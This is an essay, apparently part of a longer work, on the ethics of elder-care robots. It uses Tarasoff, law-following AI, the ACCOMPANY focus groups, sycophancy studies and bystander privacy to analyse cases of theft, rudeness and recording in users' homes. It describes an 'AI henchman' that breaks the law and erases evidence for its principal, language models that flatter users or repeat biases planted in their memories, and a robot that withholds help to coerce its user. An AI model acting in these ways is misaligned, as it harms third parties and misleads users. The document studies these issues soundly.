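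The majority based the therapists' duty on their relationship with Poddar. At common law, people generally have no duty to control what someone else does or to warn those he endangers, unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or his victim, so they owed no warning. The majority also cited older cases in which doctors were liable for not warning a patient's family about a contagious disease. There too, the duty to outsiders came from the relationship with the patient. By the same reasoning, the people who built and deployed Frank's robot would have some responsibility for protecting others from Frank that the people behind a passing delivery robot would not have.

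This duty limits the confidentiality therapists can offer. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Even then, the therapist should disclose only what is necessary to avert the danger, and do so discreetly. Justice Clark, dissenting, thought the duty would do much wider damage. He expected that some people would avoid treatment, others would hold back what they told their therapists, and patients whose therapists had disclosed what they said would stop trusting them. He also thought therapists afraid of lawsuits would have too many patients committed, and cited an estimate that institutions already held as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act. Overall, he predicted more violence. He had no results to cite because the duty was new, but the mechanism he described is plausible.

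The majority accepted that therapists predict violence badly and thought some unnecessary warnings were acceptable if they saved lives. A robot might issue many more of them, because it is in the house all day and people with dementia sometimes make angry threats that they forget within hours. Suppose that one user in a thousand is planning to hurt somebody, and that the robot's software catches nine in ten such plans but also flags one in a hundred harmless users. Among a thousand users, it would report about ten harmless people and would still miss the dangerous one a tenth of the time. These numbers are invented, but most alarms from any detector of a rare event will be false unless its false alarms are even rarer than the event.

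Frank's case differs in two ways. The robot doesn't have to predict anything, since it is helping to plan the crime. But the crime is theft, and the duty in *Tarasoff* concerns violence. The majority did mention a Californian evidence rule that lifts the therapist's privilege when a patient is dangerous to the "person or property of another" and disclosure is needed to prevent the harm. Clark replied that this rule was only about disclosure in court. Even on the majority's reading, the rule removes a privilege but doesn't impose a duty to warn. A careful robot would also have to consider that a confused man breaking into an occupied house could hurt somebody.

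### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which would rule out helping Frank steal from the start. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever it expects its principal to gain. A good henchman can still appear law-abiding, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They list erasable memory and a willingness to destroy evidence among the features that would make henchmen useful to criminals. Frank's robot has both, though they stem from its role in his therapy.

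The proposal covers software that does computer-based work and excludes robotics as a separate and slower field. Extending it to a care robot seems fair, since the argument for refusing to help with a theft does not depend on whether the assistant has a physical body.

O'Keefe and colleagues start from agency law, which already assumes that an agent will obey the law whatever the principal wants. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of their proposal, describes that doctrine as the proposal's anchor, though they use it as a guide and do not want to apply it wholesale to machines. They add that society already builds lawfulness into other artificial actors. American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law. Penalties after the fact are a weaker safeguard because offences can stay hidden, victims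 may be unable to prove what caused their loss, and the culprit may be unable to pay.

They also think it is more legitimate to constrain an AI system by law than by its developer's own moral views. Developers are a small and unrepresentative group, whereas legislatures answer to voters and courts can settle what a disputed law means. They want an agent to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" in general, rather than a short list of coded prohibitions. This is more realistic now that language models can read statutes. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the corresponding human attitude the internal point of view, in which a person treats a rule as a guide to conduct and not just a warning about penalties.

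Besides the core of criminal law, they would include constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, and they leave the rest open. Any reasonable list would include burglary. They are less certain about who, outside government, should have to use such agents. For private developers, they also consider milder rules, such as requiring them to disclose which laws their agents follow. So they do not clearly call for a statute that would bind the maker of Frank's robot, even though most of their reasons apply to it.

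A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, a forum post that introduced an earlier version of the idea, objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. Frank's robot is a counterexample because it follows the preferences of a human who likes stealing. The objection is stronger if "human preferences" means everyone's, but then someone has to combine them, which is a hard problem.

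Many critics will worry about unjust laws. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but argue that in a republic the law is more morally legitimate than any other single source of values. They also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, so an agent's obedience should not be absolute. This answer is reasonable for a democracy with working courts, but it offers little to a care robot's user in a dictatorship who wants help hiding a banned book.

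Their answer on trivial breaches is more convincing. They say that requiring obedience to every law may be too burdensome, and that it matters far more for an agent to avoid murder than jaywalking. A robot fetching urgent medicine could then jaywalk across an empty road. Someone would still have to decide which laws are serious, and a robot's maker would have a commercial interest in keeping the list of serious laws short.

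When the law is unclear, an agent that relied on its own reading might act on bizarre conclusions, so O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction must leave out illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Frank's robot would fail this test, because its reason for erasing its memory is to leave the police with less evidence. But some legal questions never reach a court, and how an agent should reason about them remains open. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is the organisers' summary of discussions among more than forty scholars and does not try to present a consensus.

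*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that much existing law relies on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI systems. When a care robot's user has dementia, the user's intent can be just as doubtful. A man who takes a neighbour's umbrella because he believes it is his own has probably not committed theft, but the neighbour has still lost an umbrella, and the robot may be able to tell whose it is. A robot that checked only whether its user was committing a crime would say nothing, when a tactful reminder would be enough.

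The last gap is harm that breaks no law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that some conduct is harmless in humans but damaging when AI systems do it with superhuman speed or on a large scale. Russell's queue-jumping robots are an everyday example. If Frank had spent his days writing a boastful memoir of his old burglaries instead of planning a new one, a law-following robot could have taken dictation, and his children, Hunter and Madison, would have suffered much the same hurt. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that obeying the law will not always be enough, and they expect that AI agents will need some new laws. They also do not rule out moral reasoning by the agents.

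### Refuse, dissuade, tell Hunter or tell the police

The views give different instructions to a robot whose user has just proposed robbing Jake.

| View | Refuse to help | Talk Frank out of it | Tell Hunter | Tell the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to Frank alone | Only if he is likely to be caught | Only if he is likely to be caught | Only if it helps Frank | Only if it helps Frank |
| A role with outside limits | Yes | Yes, and find him another project | Perhaps, if he would go ahead anyway | Rarely |
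| *Tarasoff*, extended to robots | Not addressed | One possible precaution | If someone faces serious violence | If someone faces serious violence |
| Law-following AI | Yes | Optional | Optional | Only if a law requires it |

Refusing to help with the theft is the easiest choice to defend. It reveals nothing about Frank, and it may be enough to stop him, since his memory is failing and he may not manage alone. The refusal should cover only the theft. If the robot also stopped cooking for him until he gave up the idea, it would be using his dependence to coerce him.

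The robot should try to talk Frank out of the burglary, although Madison's failure to talk him out of keeping the robot suggests that he is not easily persuaded. Elder draws on the Confucian duty to remonstrate with one's elders when they go wrong, which treats objecting as part of caring for them. The robot should give Frank honest reasons, such as how the theft would affect Hunter. It could probably scare him off by lying about a new alarm, but then Frank could not trust what it told him about his pills.

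Whether to tell Hunter is a harder decision. He bought the robot, he knows his father, and he can do things the robot can't, such as quietly returning a stolen book. But Frank is the user and an adult, and he may reasonably object to a machine that informs on him to his son. Clark's worry also applies here, because a man who knows his robot may report him will plan in another room or switch it off, and then it can't dissuade him or remind him to eat. On balance, the robot should tell Hunter if Frank is going ahead despite its refusal or has already stolen something, but it should warn Frank first. This would be much fairer if Frank had known from the first day that the robot might do this.

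Calling the police about a planned theft seems excessive as a first step. The *Tarasoff* majority wanted therapists to disclose no more than the danger required, and Frank's son Hunter can probably stop the burglary without exposing a sick man to arrest. The case for calling the police is stronger if Frank takes a weapon or picks a house where people are asleep, or if Hunter does nothing. Even then, a law-following robot would not necessarily call, because the duty not to commit a crime is separate from any duty to report one.

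After the theft, keeping quiet is also different from destroying evidence. Someone might reasonably think that a care robot need not volunteer its recordings to the police, but still object when it urges Frank to erase them. The closest human parallel in *Tarasoff* is the alleged order to destroy Moore's notes. Erasing the recordings is also a bad idea for a practical reason, because Frank is losing his memory and the robot may hold the only reliable record of where the jewels are and whom to return them to.

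## A user who mistreats her daughter and cleaners: the Nina scenario

People with care robots are far more likely to be rude to those who look after them than to plan a burglary like Frank's. A robot in the room has to do something, even if it only carries on as usual. *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) describes how older people and carers in three countries reacted to the idea of a robot that refuses to help its user until she asks politely.

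### The ACCOMPANY focus groups

The study belonged to ACCOMPANY, a European project developing a robot companion for older people who live alone, think clearly and are starting to become frail. Its robot, the Care-O-bot, could move around the home and fetch things with its arm. Users could squeeze its tablet to call it urgently, and a face on the screen looked annoyed if they squeezed it for every request. The designers intended the annoyed face partly to keep isolated users familiar with ordinary norms of patience and politeness, so the scenario exaggerates a feature the project was already building.

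*Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK: nine groups of older people (55 participants, aged 62 to 95), six of informal carers (30) and six of formal carers (38). The groups discussed the Nina scenario and three other written scenarios. In one, Marie, who has leg ulcers, ignores the robot's prompts to move about. In another, an 89-year-old man resists his daughter's plan to get him onto an online fishing forum. In the third, Louis falls about once a week and plays online poker through the robot, and his daughters-in-law want it to block the poker site and tell them about every fall.

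Draper and Sorell explain in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016) that they wrote the scenarios to bring six values into conflict: autonomy, independence, safety, privacy, social connectedness and "enablement", which means gaining or regaining everyday skills. Focus groups suit this purpose because people have to give reasons and listen to other people's. But they can't show how common a view is, and the British carers, for example, were one group of four informal carers and one of six formal carers. Draper and Sorell also accept that building the scenarios around their own six values almost certainly biased the results, since other stories might have prompted other values. The participants were also responding to written scenarios, and living with a robot that won't fetch a drink might change their minds in either direction.

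### How the groups divided over Nina

Nina is 70 and had a stroke two years ago. She has recovered the use of her arm, but one side of her face droops slightly, which makes her self-conscious. Since the stroke she has become irritable and impatient. She often shouts at her daughter and complains angrily about her condition, and her daughter has come to dread visiting. Two cleaners have refused to keep working for her because she was so rude and demanding. She is usually polite to her friends. When she asks for something sharply, her Care-O-bot encourages her to say please and thank you and won't help until she does. Nina finds this infuriating and insists that someone reprogram the robot to do what she asks regardless of how she says it.

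Draper and Sorell leave open who chose this setting. They assume that Nina knew about it when she agreed to have the robot.

Participants in all three kinds of group worried that the stroke had caused Nina's rudeness, either directly or through her feelings about it. If so, they thought, her daughter and carers should put up with it and the robot should do as she asked. But one Dutch formal carer pointed out that Nina manages to be civil to her friends, which suggests she has some control. (It is not conclusive, because people often use up their patience on friends and have none left for family.)

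When participants assumed that Nina could control herself, they disagreed. Some approved of the robot for her own sake, because cleaners would stay and her daughter would visit more often. Others thought rudeness was wrong in itself, and a few of them included rudeness towards a machine. Others thought the way Nina treated her daughter and cleaners justified using the robot to change her behaviour.

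Opponents often said that a machine cannot suffer from rudeness. One British participant contrasted the robot with a cleaner, who is entitled to demand respect and leave if she doesn't get it. A few thought Nina might benefit from taking her anger out on something without feelings. Others objected to a robot treating a woman of seventy like a naughty child, and one older French participant said that if the daughter disliked Nina's behaviour she could visit less often. Some found the robot frightening, because it might mistake an urgent request for a rude one.

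Across the four scenarios, Draper and Sorell found that participants tended to put autonomy first when values conflicted. Serious danger was the main exception. If Louis stayed on the floor after a fall, most participants thought the robot should call for help whatever he wanted. Otherwise they looked for ways to avoid a confrontation. Older people talked about compromise, informal carers about persuasion and formal carers about negotiation, and the formal carers were the least willing to give way, partly because they had other clients waiting. (Some also feared that the robot would monitor their own work.)

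Some participants also settled disputes by giving the robot a role. They expected a robot servant to obey, but thought a robot nurse shouldn't offer Louis a game of poker because a human nurse wouldn't. Others imagined that the user had agreed to the robot's behaviour before it arrived, and held the user to that agreement.

Participants allowed people more leeway than robots. One suggested a kind trick, in which someone would open the fishing forum in front of the 89-year-old as if by accident. Many thought that persuasion was a human skill and that a robot would only nag. Conversational software has improved much since 2014, so this objection is probably weaker now, but the worry about a robot withholding help from someone who needs it has not changed.

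### The case for Nina's robot

Draper and Sorell defend the robot, within limits. They begin with the excuse participants made for Nina, that she can't control her rudeness. If that is true, they argue, her rudeness is not an exercise of her autonomy, so respect for her autonomy is no reason to tolerate it. The rudeness also hurts other people. The daughter is in the worst position because she has stronger obligations to Nina than the cleaners, who can resign.

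They then argue that the robot should follow the norms of rehabilitation, rather than act simply as Nina's servant and follow her wishes from moment to moment. Its purpose is to support her rehabilitation or independence, with her general consent. Society excuses ill people from some ordinary duties, such as working or being polite, and in return expects them to cooperate with their recovery. A physiotherapist may likewise make a patient do uncomfortable exercises if the exercises do more good than harm, the therapist keeps the discomfort to a minimum, and the patient has agreed to both the aim and the method. In the authors' view, a robot may do whatever a human may do on these terms, provided that the safeguards are the same.

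They do not think a patient's inability to give that agreement necessarily rules the method out, because the need for agreement came from respect for autonomy. They add that discomfort may be worse for someone who doesn't understand the reason for it. They also concede that standing up to Nina may properly be a job for her daughter and cleaners.

The point about autonomy is right, but it removes only one reason to tolerate Nina's behaviour. Penalising her for what she can't help is harsh and may not work. If she can't stop herself snapping, a robot that withholds her tea until she says "please" may leave her without tea and teach her nothing. If she can stop herself, the method is more likely to work, but her rudeness is then her own choice, so her autonomy is again a reason to tolerate it. That doesn't give her a right to abuse her daughter. Whether or not she can control herself, the best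 reason to intervene is that she is hurting other people.

However, the robot's rule doesn't take that harm into account, because it depends only on how Nina speaks to the robot. She could be polite to the robot, scream at her daughter and still get all of its help. The rule protects her daughter only if politeness to a machine carries over to people. Participants who wanted Nina to vent at the robot assumed the opposite, that she would then take less anger out on her daughter, and focus groups can't test either assumption.

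Nina's consent is also doubtful, because she now wants the setting removed. A patient can tell a physiotherapist to stop, and Draper and Sorell note that patients can switch off the machines that exercise their limbs. If Nina's robot overrides her objection, she lacks the safeguard these patients have. A defender could reply that she agreed to the rule so that it would hold on her bad days. That is a good reply if she did agree to it in those terms.

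### A machine that disciplines its user

A cleaner who walks out is protecting herself, but the robot has nothing of its own to protect, so withholding help would only put pressure on Nina, much as withholding Frank's meals would have put pressure on him. In Marie's scenario, participants feared that she would become dehydrated if she and the robot each held out for the other to fetch her drinks.

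The rule also requires the robot to judge tone. Akinrintoyo and Salomons' therapy robot often failed to recognize even its users' words, and a stroke can change how a person's voice sounds. Someone who shouts at the robot may be having another stroke. A designer could make the robot respond to anything that might be urgent, but it would then often respond to users who shout at it.

Making an adult say please before she gets a drink is also demeaning. Draper and Sorell warn designers about robots that coax older people with "let's do it together", because this can treat a refusal as childish stubbornness when the person has reasons for it. Nina's robot does worse by that standard, because it never gives her a reason to think about her daughter. After the focus groups, Draper and Sorell concluded that a persuasive robot may be preferable to a persistent one, since a machine that never tires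 can wear a person down.

The robot could bring the tea first and then tell Nina that she had been unkind to her daughter. This would remove most of the coercion and the danger, because she would get help whether or not she was polite. It would probably be less effective at getting her to say please, but good manners towards the robot were only a means of protecting the people around her.

### A duty to remonstrate

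Elder thinks Draper and Sorell rely too heavily on Nina's return to society. Their argument would be weak for a hospice patient, who may have no wider social life to return to, or for someone whose memory is too poor for them to learn from correction. Elder thinks Nina's relationship with her daughter matters whether or not it helps Nina recover.

The alternative draws on filial piety, the duty to care for one's parents, which is central to Confucian ethics. Elder, following the scholar Yong Huang, argues that the classic texts reject the common view that filial piety means obedience. In one story, a student suggests that obeying one's parents is filial. Confucius calls him shallow and says that a child's objections will keep a father from acting improperly. Xunzi, a later Confucian, says a child should disobey when obedience would endanger the parents, disgrace them, or lead to an uncivilised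 life. The child should object gently, in a low voice and with a pleasant expression.

Caring for a parent can also require the child to protect herself. The legendary king Shun had abusive parents who would have forbidden him to marry, so he married without asking. One reason in the *Mencius* is that staying unmarried would have made him resent them. By the same reasoning, Nina's daughter can refuse to be shouted at and still be a good daughter, because she will find it hard to stay fond of her mother if she dreads every visit. The shouting harms Nina too, since it makes her a worse mother.

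Elder would allow a robot to insist on polite requests, and suggests it could also object when the user insults someone else in the room. This fixes the main fault in the original rule, because the robot would respond when the user insulted her daughter. The robot could also take over jobs that cause quarrels, such as medicine reminders, so that visits were less of a struggle.

Users direct more sexist abuse at voice assistants with feminine personas, so Elder thinks designers have a reason to avoid making care robots seem feminine, even if some users would be slightly more comfortable with a feminine robot. The same reasoning counts against offering Nina a robot to shout at. She would be practising abuse even though the robot wouldn't suffer, and relatives who have lived with shouting may find it disturbing to hear.

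This account explains the daughter's claim better than the cleaners'. Elder extends filial concern to paid carers, but a cleaner who comes for two hours a week may have no relationship with Nina worth preserving. The cleaner is still entitled not to be insulted at work, even if Nina could easily replace her, because this is a universal norm that doesn't depend on what is good for Nina. The account is also less convincing when a parent has been abusive for decades, because the child may be better off staying away.

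The Mohists, philosophical rivals of the early Confucians, criticised them more broadly for giving priority to family, because they held that concern should be impartial. In Elder's summary, Mengzi (Mencius) replied that people learn to care through close relationships and can then extend that care to others, including through political institutions that support old and vulnerable people in general.

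Mengzi's reply is about human psychology, and it doesn't transfer to a robot. A robot doesn't have to love Nina before it can treat her cleaner decently, since its designers can build in both from the start. Its partiality towards Nina needs another defence, such as her dependence on it. The reply does apply to Nina's daughter. If the robot did so much that she stopped looking after her mother, she would lose some of the practice that, according to Mengzi, teaches people to care about anyone.

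### Can a robot take a daughter's place?

Confucius distinguished providing for a parent's physical needs from caring for the parent with respect and feeling. A robot can do the first, but there is little reason to think that present robots can do the second. A child's standing to object also comes partly from the fact that her parent's disgrace reflects on her. The robot doesn't share Nina's disgrace and has no memories of a childhood with her, so it can't hold a filial role in the full sense.

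Elder's argument doesn't require it to. On this account, whoever can object effectively with the least damage to the relationship should be the one to do it. The texts also praise ministers and friends who remonstrate. A machine may sometimes do better than a relative, because Nina is less likely to feel that it has turned against her.

Elder supports this division of labour with a passage in the *Analects*. A man boasts that people in his province are so upright that a son would report his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that in his own village fathers and sons don't disclose each other's wrongdoing. On Huang's reading, the law should still deal with the thief, while the son keeps his father's trust so that he can correct him. Similarly, a robot could enforce civility impersonally and leave Nina's daughter free to talk to her gently.

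This works only if Nina sees the robot as independent of her daughter. If her daughter chose the setting, Nina may hear every rebuke as coming from her, and resent her for using a machine to scold her. Elder also describes a system for a man with dementia that, when he went near the front door at night, played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. The recording relied openly on his trust in her. If the system had used her voice to scold him, he might have lost that trust.

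### Robots that learn a user's prejudices

A robot that adapts to its user may lose the manners its designers gave it. Elder warns that such a robot could learn to accommodate a user's abuse or racism, or even to reproduce it. Nina's robot might learn that she is happiest when it never mentions her daughter's feelings. Another user might make racist remarks about her home aide and ask her robot to write the weekly note to the care agency. If the robot had absorbed her opinions, it might describe the aide as careless or untrustworthy without using a slur, and the aide could lose her job.

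This can happen through memory, when software stores a profile of the user and gives it to the model with each request. It can also happen through training, if the makers reward the answers users like best. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much "sycophancy".

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 US students. They had five language models give personal advice with and without this material, and checked whether the answers contained any criticism of the person asking. Adding a stored profile of the user increased over-agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. All of these models are now old. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with memory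 systems than with plain chat histories, especially because of the step that extracts memories from a conversation, possibly because a summary keeps the user's opinion but loses the circumstances in which she expressed it.

The robot can properly agree with Nina when she is right, for example if her daughter did forget her birthday. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only agreement with claims that the model should have challenged. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points. The users were synthetic and a language model did the grading, although its judgements matched those of most human raters about 92% of the time.

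They also looked at the human ratings that developers use in training. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23 percentage points. In a dataset that sampled people in five countries to study diverse values, raters slightly favoured the less validating one. Training on ratings can therefore encourage flattery, depending on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge.

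*PersistBench* (2026) comes closest to the case of the prejudiced user. It put false biases and extreme opinions into a user's stored memories, then asked models questions that did not call for the user's point of view. The models repeated the bias without any pressure to do so.

A flattering robot could also make Nina's quarrels harder to mend. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who consulted a sycophantic AI about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who consulted one that wasn't. Their willingness was 28% lower when they read a hypothetical conversation and 10% lower when they chatted live. The live result is probably the better guide to life with a robot. The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants still trusted it more and were more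 inclined to use it again, so a company that relied on Nina's satisfaction scores would end up building a robot that flatters her.

None of these studies tested a care robot, and the effects they found in text chats, a few percentage points, may be larger or smaller over months in someone's home. But makers can already limit what a robot learns. It may need to know that Nina likes her tea at four and hears better on one side. It has much less need to store her opinion of her cleaner, and a note to an agency can cover only times and tasks. These limits won't settle every case, because a prejudiced complaint can be true. A user who dislikes foreigners may still be right that her aide is stealing from her, and a robot that had learned to discount everything she said about the aide would wrongly dismiss her complaint.

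## A robot that records carers, visitors and neighbours

If a user suspects an aide of stealing, a recording could confirm the theft or clear her. But to capture the moment something went missing, the robot would have to film her whole shift and everyone else who came to the house.

Marie, the woman with leg ulcers in the ACCOMPANY focus groups, makes a good example, because a nurse visits her and she isn't honest with the nurse about how little she moves. Suppose that her robot has a camera, a microphone and a log of events. It follows her around her flat to check that she gets up and takes her antibiotics, and her daughter can see its reports on a phone. (The robot's equipment, the daughter and the day that follows are invented.)

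The nurse arrives at 9:20, changes the dressing and leaves at 9:38. While she works, she complains about her manager and says her back hurts. At two, a friend comes for coffee and talks about her son's drinking. At five, a neighbour and his small daughter bring up a parcel, and the robot follows Marie to the door.

| | Camera | Microphone | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Her face, and how she dresses the wound | Her remarks about her manager and her back | An 18-minute visit |
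| Friend | Her face, and that she cried | Her son's drinking | How often she comes and how long she stays |
| Neighbour | His face, his child, and his own front door across the landing | What he says to the child | When he called |

The log may matter most to the nurse, even though it looks harmless. If her agency bills for half an hour and the log shows an eighteen-minute visit, she appears to be cheating, even if she spent the next ten minutes on the phone to Marie's doctor. Replacing the camera with a door sensor wouldn't help her, because the sensor would still show how long she stayed.

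Marie can look at all of this. Her daughter gets the reports and perhaps the live picture, the nursing agency gets the health record, and the manufacturer may keep the video to improve its software. A relative who calls through the robot's screen also sees whoever is in the room. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, describe a call that comes in while the user is in her bedroom with a visitor. They think the user's choice should count for a lot there, but suggest an exception if the visitor is a care worker who is treating or bathing her.

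### What Marie can agree to

Marie can waive her own privacy but not the nurse's. She decides who enters her flat and on what terms, so entering could be taken as agreeing to be recorded. That is reasonable for the friend if Marie told her about the robot beforehand and would happily have switched it off. The nurse can't leave without abandoning a patient and perhaps losing her job, so staying is weak evidence that she agrees. The neighbour only came to hand over a parcel and may not have known about the robot until he saw it.

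Help Net Security's *Connected homes* describes a study in which researchers in Budapest read the privacy policies of twenty camera and doorbell companies. Most of the companies made the device's owner responsible for protecting bystanders. Under such a policy, Marie, who is 78, would have to ask a nurse she depends on to consent to data processing that Marie probably couldn't explain.

A signed consent agreement may not settle what someone agreed to. Intimate images from the homes of people testing Roomba vacuum cleaners ended up on Facebook. The manufacturer, iRobot, stressed that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements. Testers strongly disputed that volunteering meant signing away all their privacy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

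The robot's recording doesn't fade like a human aide's memory, and it can show a stranger exactly what happened that afternoon, which an aide can't do. These differences matter even though, as a defender of the robot could point out, an aide would also have seen the nurse and overheard the friend, and nobody needs a guest's permission to remember her visit.

### The robot as a check on carers

*Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) uses the ACCOMPANY focus groups to study what happens when a robot joins the "care triad" of an older person, formal carers and informal carers. Some formal carers worried about being monitored. One, in the Netherlands, compared the robot to Big Brother and feared that somebody could program it "to turn against me".

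Jenkins and Draper think it legitimate to use a robot to police care, because older people shouldn't suffer poor care or neglect from anyone. The robot could also check on relatives, such as a son who gives his mother a drink to help her sleep and leaves the nurse with a sicker patient later. But they also think an older person may lose faith in her carer if she knows the robot is checking on them. This is their own argument, since the focus groups didn't test whether a robot would catch abuse or damage trust.

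The case for checking is still strong. A user with dementia may forget that someone handled her roughly, or other people may not believe her, and a private home often has no other witness. An honest nurse may also prefer a recording to having only her word against a confused patient's.

A care robot's recordings can expose abuse only if somebody looks at them. If the robot's user, Marie, is being hurt by her daughter, and the daughter runs the app, the camera gives the daughter another means of control and she can delete the evidence. Ramanayake and Nallur mention a related risk, that a malicious relative could use the robot to watch the patient and eavesdrop on care workers. A system meant to reveal abuse therefore has to give access to someone outside the family, such as a safeguarding officer who can open stored footage after a complaint or an unexplained bruise.

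Older people were the most willing to let the robot monitor health and report to professionals, which surprised Jenkins and Draper because it was the older people's privacy at stake. One thought there was no point having the robot if it didn't do this, though others called such monitoring unethical. A British formal carer suggested that Marie and her nurse go through a printout together, which would be less invasive than the robot contradicting Marie in front of the nurse.

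Keeping information from third parties, such as relatives, can also hurt them. Protecting the user's confidentiality may mean that the robot should report only to the healthcare team. A daughter who used to note how often her mother got out of her chair would then know less than she did before the robot came. Jenkins and Draper worry that she might feel she ranked below the robot and start to help less.

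### Remote operators

Like 1X's NEO, the humanoid cleaning robots from the San Francisco company Tau Robotics have remote human operators. Tau began hiring out the robots in July 2026 for $30 an hour. According to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026), a trained operator shares control of each robot with AI software and watches through cameras on its head and wrists. Supervisors and support staff can see the footage if there is a complaint or a safety problem, and engineers and outside contractors also have access. Tau trains its models on the video without blurring faces, and customers cannot refuse the recording. The operator can talk to people in the home but can't hear them, because the microphones are off. The Gadgeteer (2026) adds that the terms give Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage.

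Tau's robots clean and don't look after anyone, but Marie might well hire one, since scrubbing a floor is hard with leg ulcers. A reporter who had one in their apartment explains in MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) that Tau sets the price with data collection in mind, so customers get an inexpensive clean in return for letting Tau collect training data in their homes. If the nurse arrives during the session, her face goes into the training data and she gets nothing for it.

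According to OODA Loop, 1X plans to deliver its NEO robot by December 2026. The owner has to let a 1X employee into each remote session by voice or phone. But BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the employee can hear the home as well as see it, so blurring a visiting friend's face does little to protect her privacy if she is talking about her son. SMARTmania reports that an owner can also steer NEO with a virtual-reality headset from anywhere in the world. A nurse might mind being watched this way by a patient's son more than by a 1X employee, because the son knows who she is and can complain to her agency.

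Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 does so "because you're okay with that social contract". He meant that the company needs data from homes to improve the product. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* includes a statement that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. The buyer makes both of these choices, even when the person in the home with the robot is a visiting nurse.

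### Contextual integrity

Information about third parties can sometimes leave Marie's flat acceptably. The nurse's notes on the wound go to the nurse's agency after every visit, and nobody minds. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. On her account, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Describing a flow means stating whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence or because the law requires it. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation, even if the information was never secret.

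The friend told Marie about her son in confidence. If a transcript reaches Marie's daughter, someone new has the information, and it is no longer shared in confidence. This may be worse than a remote operator hearing it, because the daughter may know the son. It is appropriate for the nurse's agency to receive her notes on the wound, but her remark about her own back is a different kind of information, and she might not want her employer to have it. Anyone on the landing could have seen the neighbour with his parcel, but a year's record of when he comes and goes reveals much more than a single sighting, even though each entry is harmless on its own.

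Nissenbaum thinks a flow of information that breaks with custom can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. Care is meant to benefit the patient, so sending a safeguarding officer a clip of rough handling passes this test easily. Ranking nurses every month by the length of their visits probably fails it, because longer visits aren't necessarily better.

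The theory is harder to apply where norms are new or disputed, as they are for robots at home. Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, used it to study privacy judgements from the points of view of smart-home owners and bystanders. They warn that bystanders' preferences vary and may differ from those of the main users, so a designer who asks only buyers will miss these differences. Custom can also favour whoever has more power. Saqib, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes*, list monitoring domestic workers among the ordinary uses of smart-home devices, but a cleaner who is used to cameras may still object to them.

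### The household exemption

European Union data protection law exempts what a private individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept an address book on a computer would have legal duties to everybody in it. In the 2014 *Ryneš* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how far the exemption covers cameras at home.

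After several attacks on his house in the Czech Republic, František Ryneš fixed a camera under its eaves. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window, he gave the police the recording, which led them to two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording's legality. The court held that filming even part of a public space from a private home is not a purely personal or household activity, so it is not exempt from data protection law. It added that the law could still take account of Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his property and family. Such a camera may therefore be lawful, but its owner needs a legal ground for filming and has duties to the people filmed, such as informing them.

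The judgment probably applies when Marie's robot films through her open front door, although a shared landing is less clearly public than a footpath. It doesn't settle how the law treats recordings made indoors. If Marie keeps a video of her friend's visit on the robot and shows it to nobody, the exemption very likely covers her. A recording she makes to check on a nurse's work is harder to call purely personal, even if she makes it in her own living room, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

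The exemption covers only individuals, so a nursing agency that installed the robot couldn't rely on it. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the earlier rules in 2018, also still applies to companies that provide the means for exempt household processing. A manufacturer that trained its models on the nurse's face would need its own legal ground, and Marie's agreement wouldn't count as the nurse's consent. Visitors to Tau's customers can't rely on these rules, because its cleaners work only in San Francisco.

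### Recording lights, guest modes and deletion

Coloured rings on NEO's head change when a remote employee is in control. Amazon says its home robot Astro gives a visible or audible signal when it streams audio to the cloud. Such signals help people who know what they mean, but a neighbour who meets the robot once may not know. A robot that monitors its user all day would also show its light all day, and people would probably stop noticing the light.

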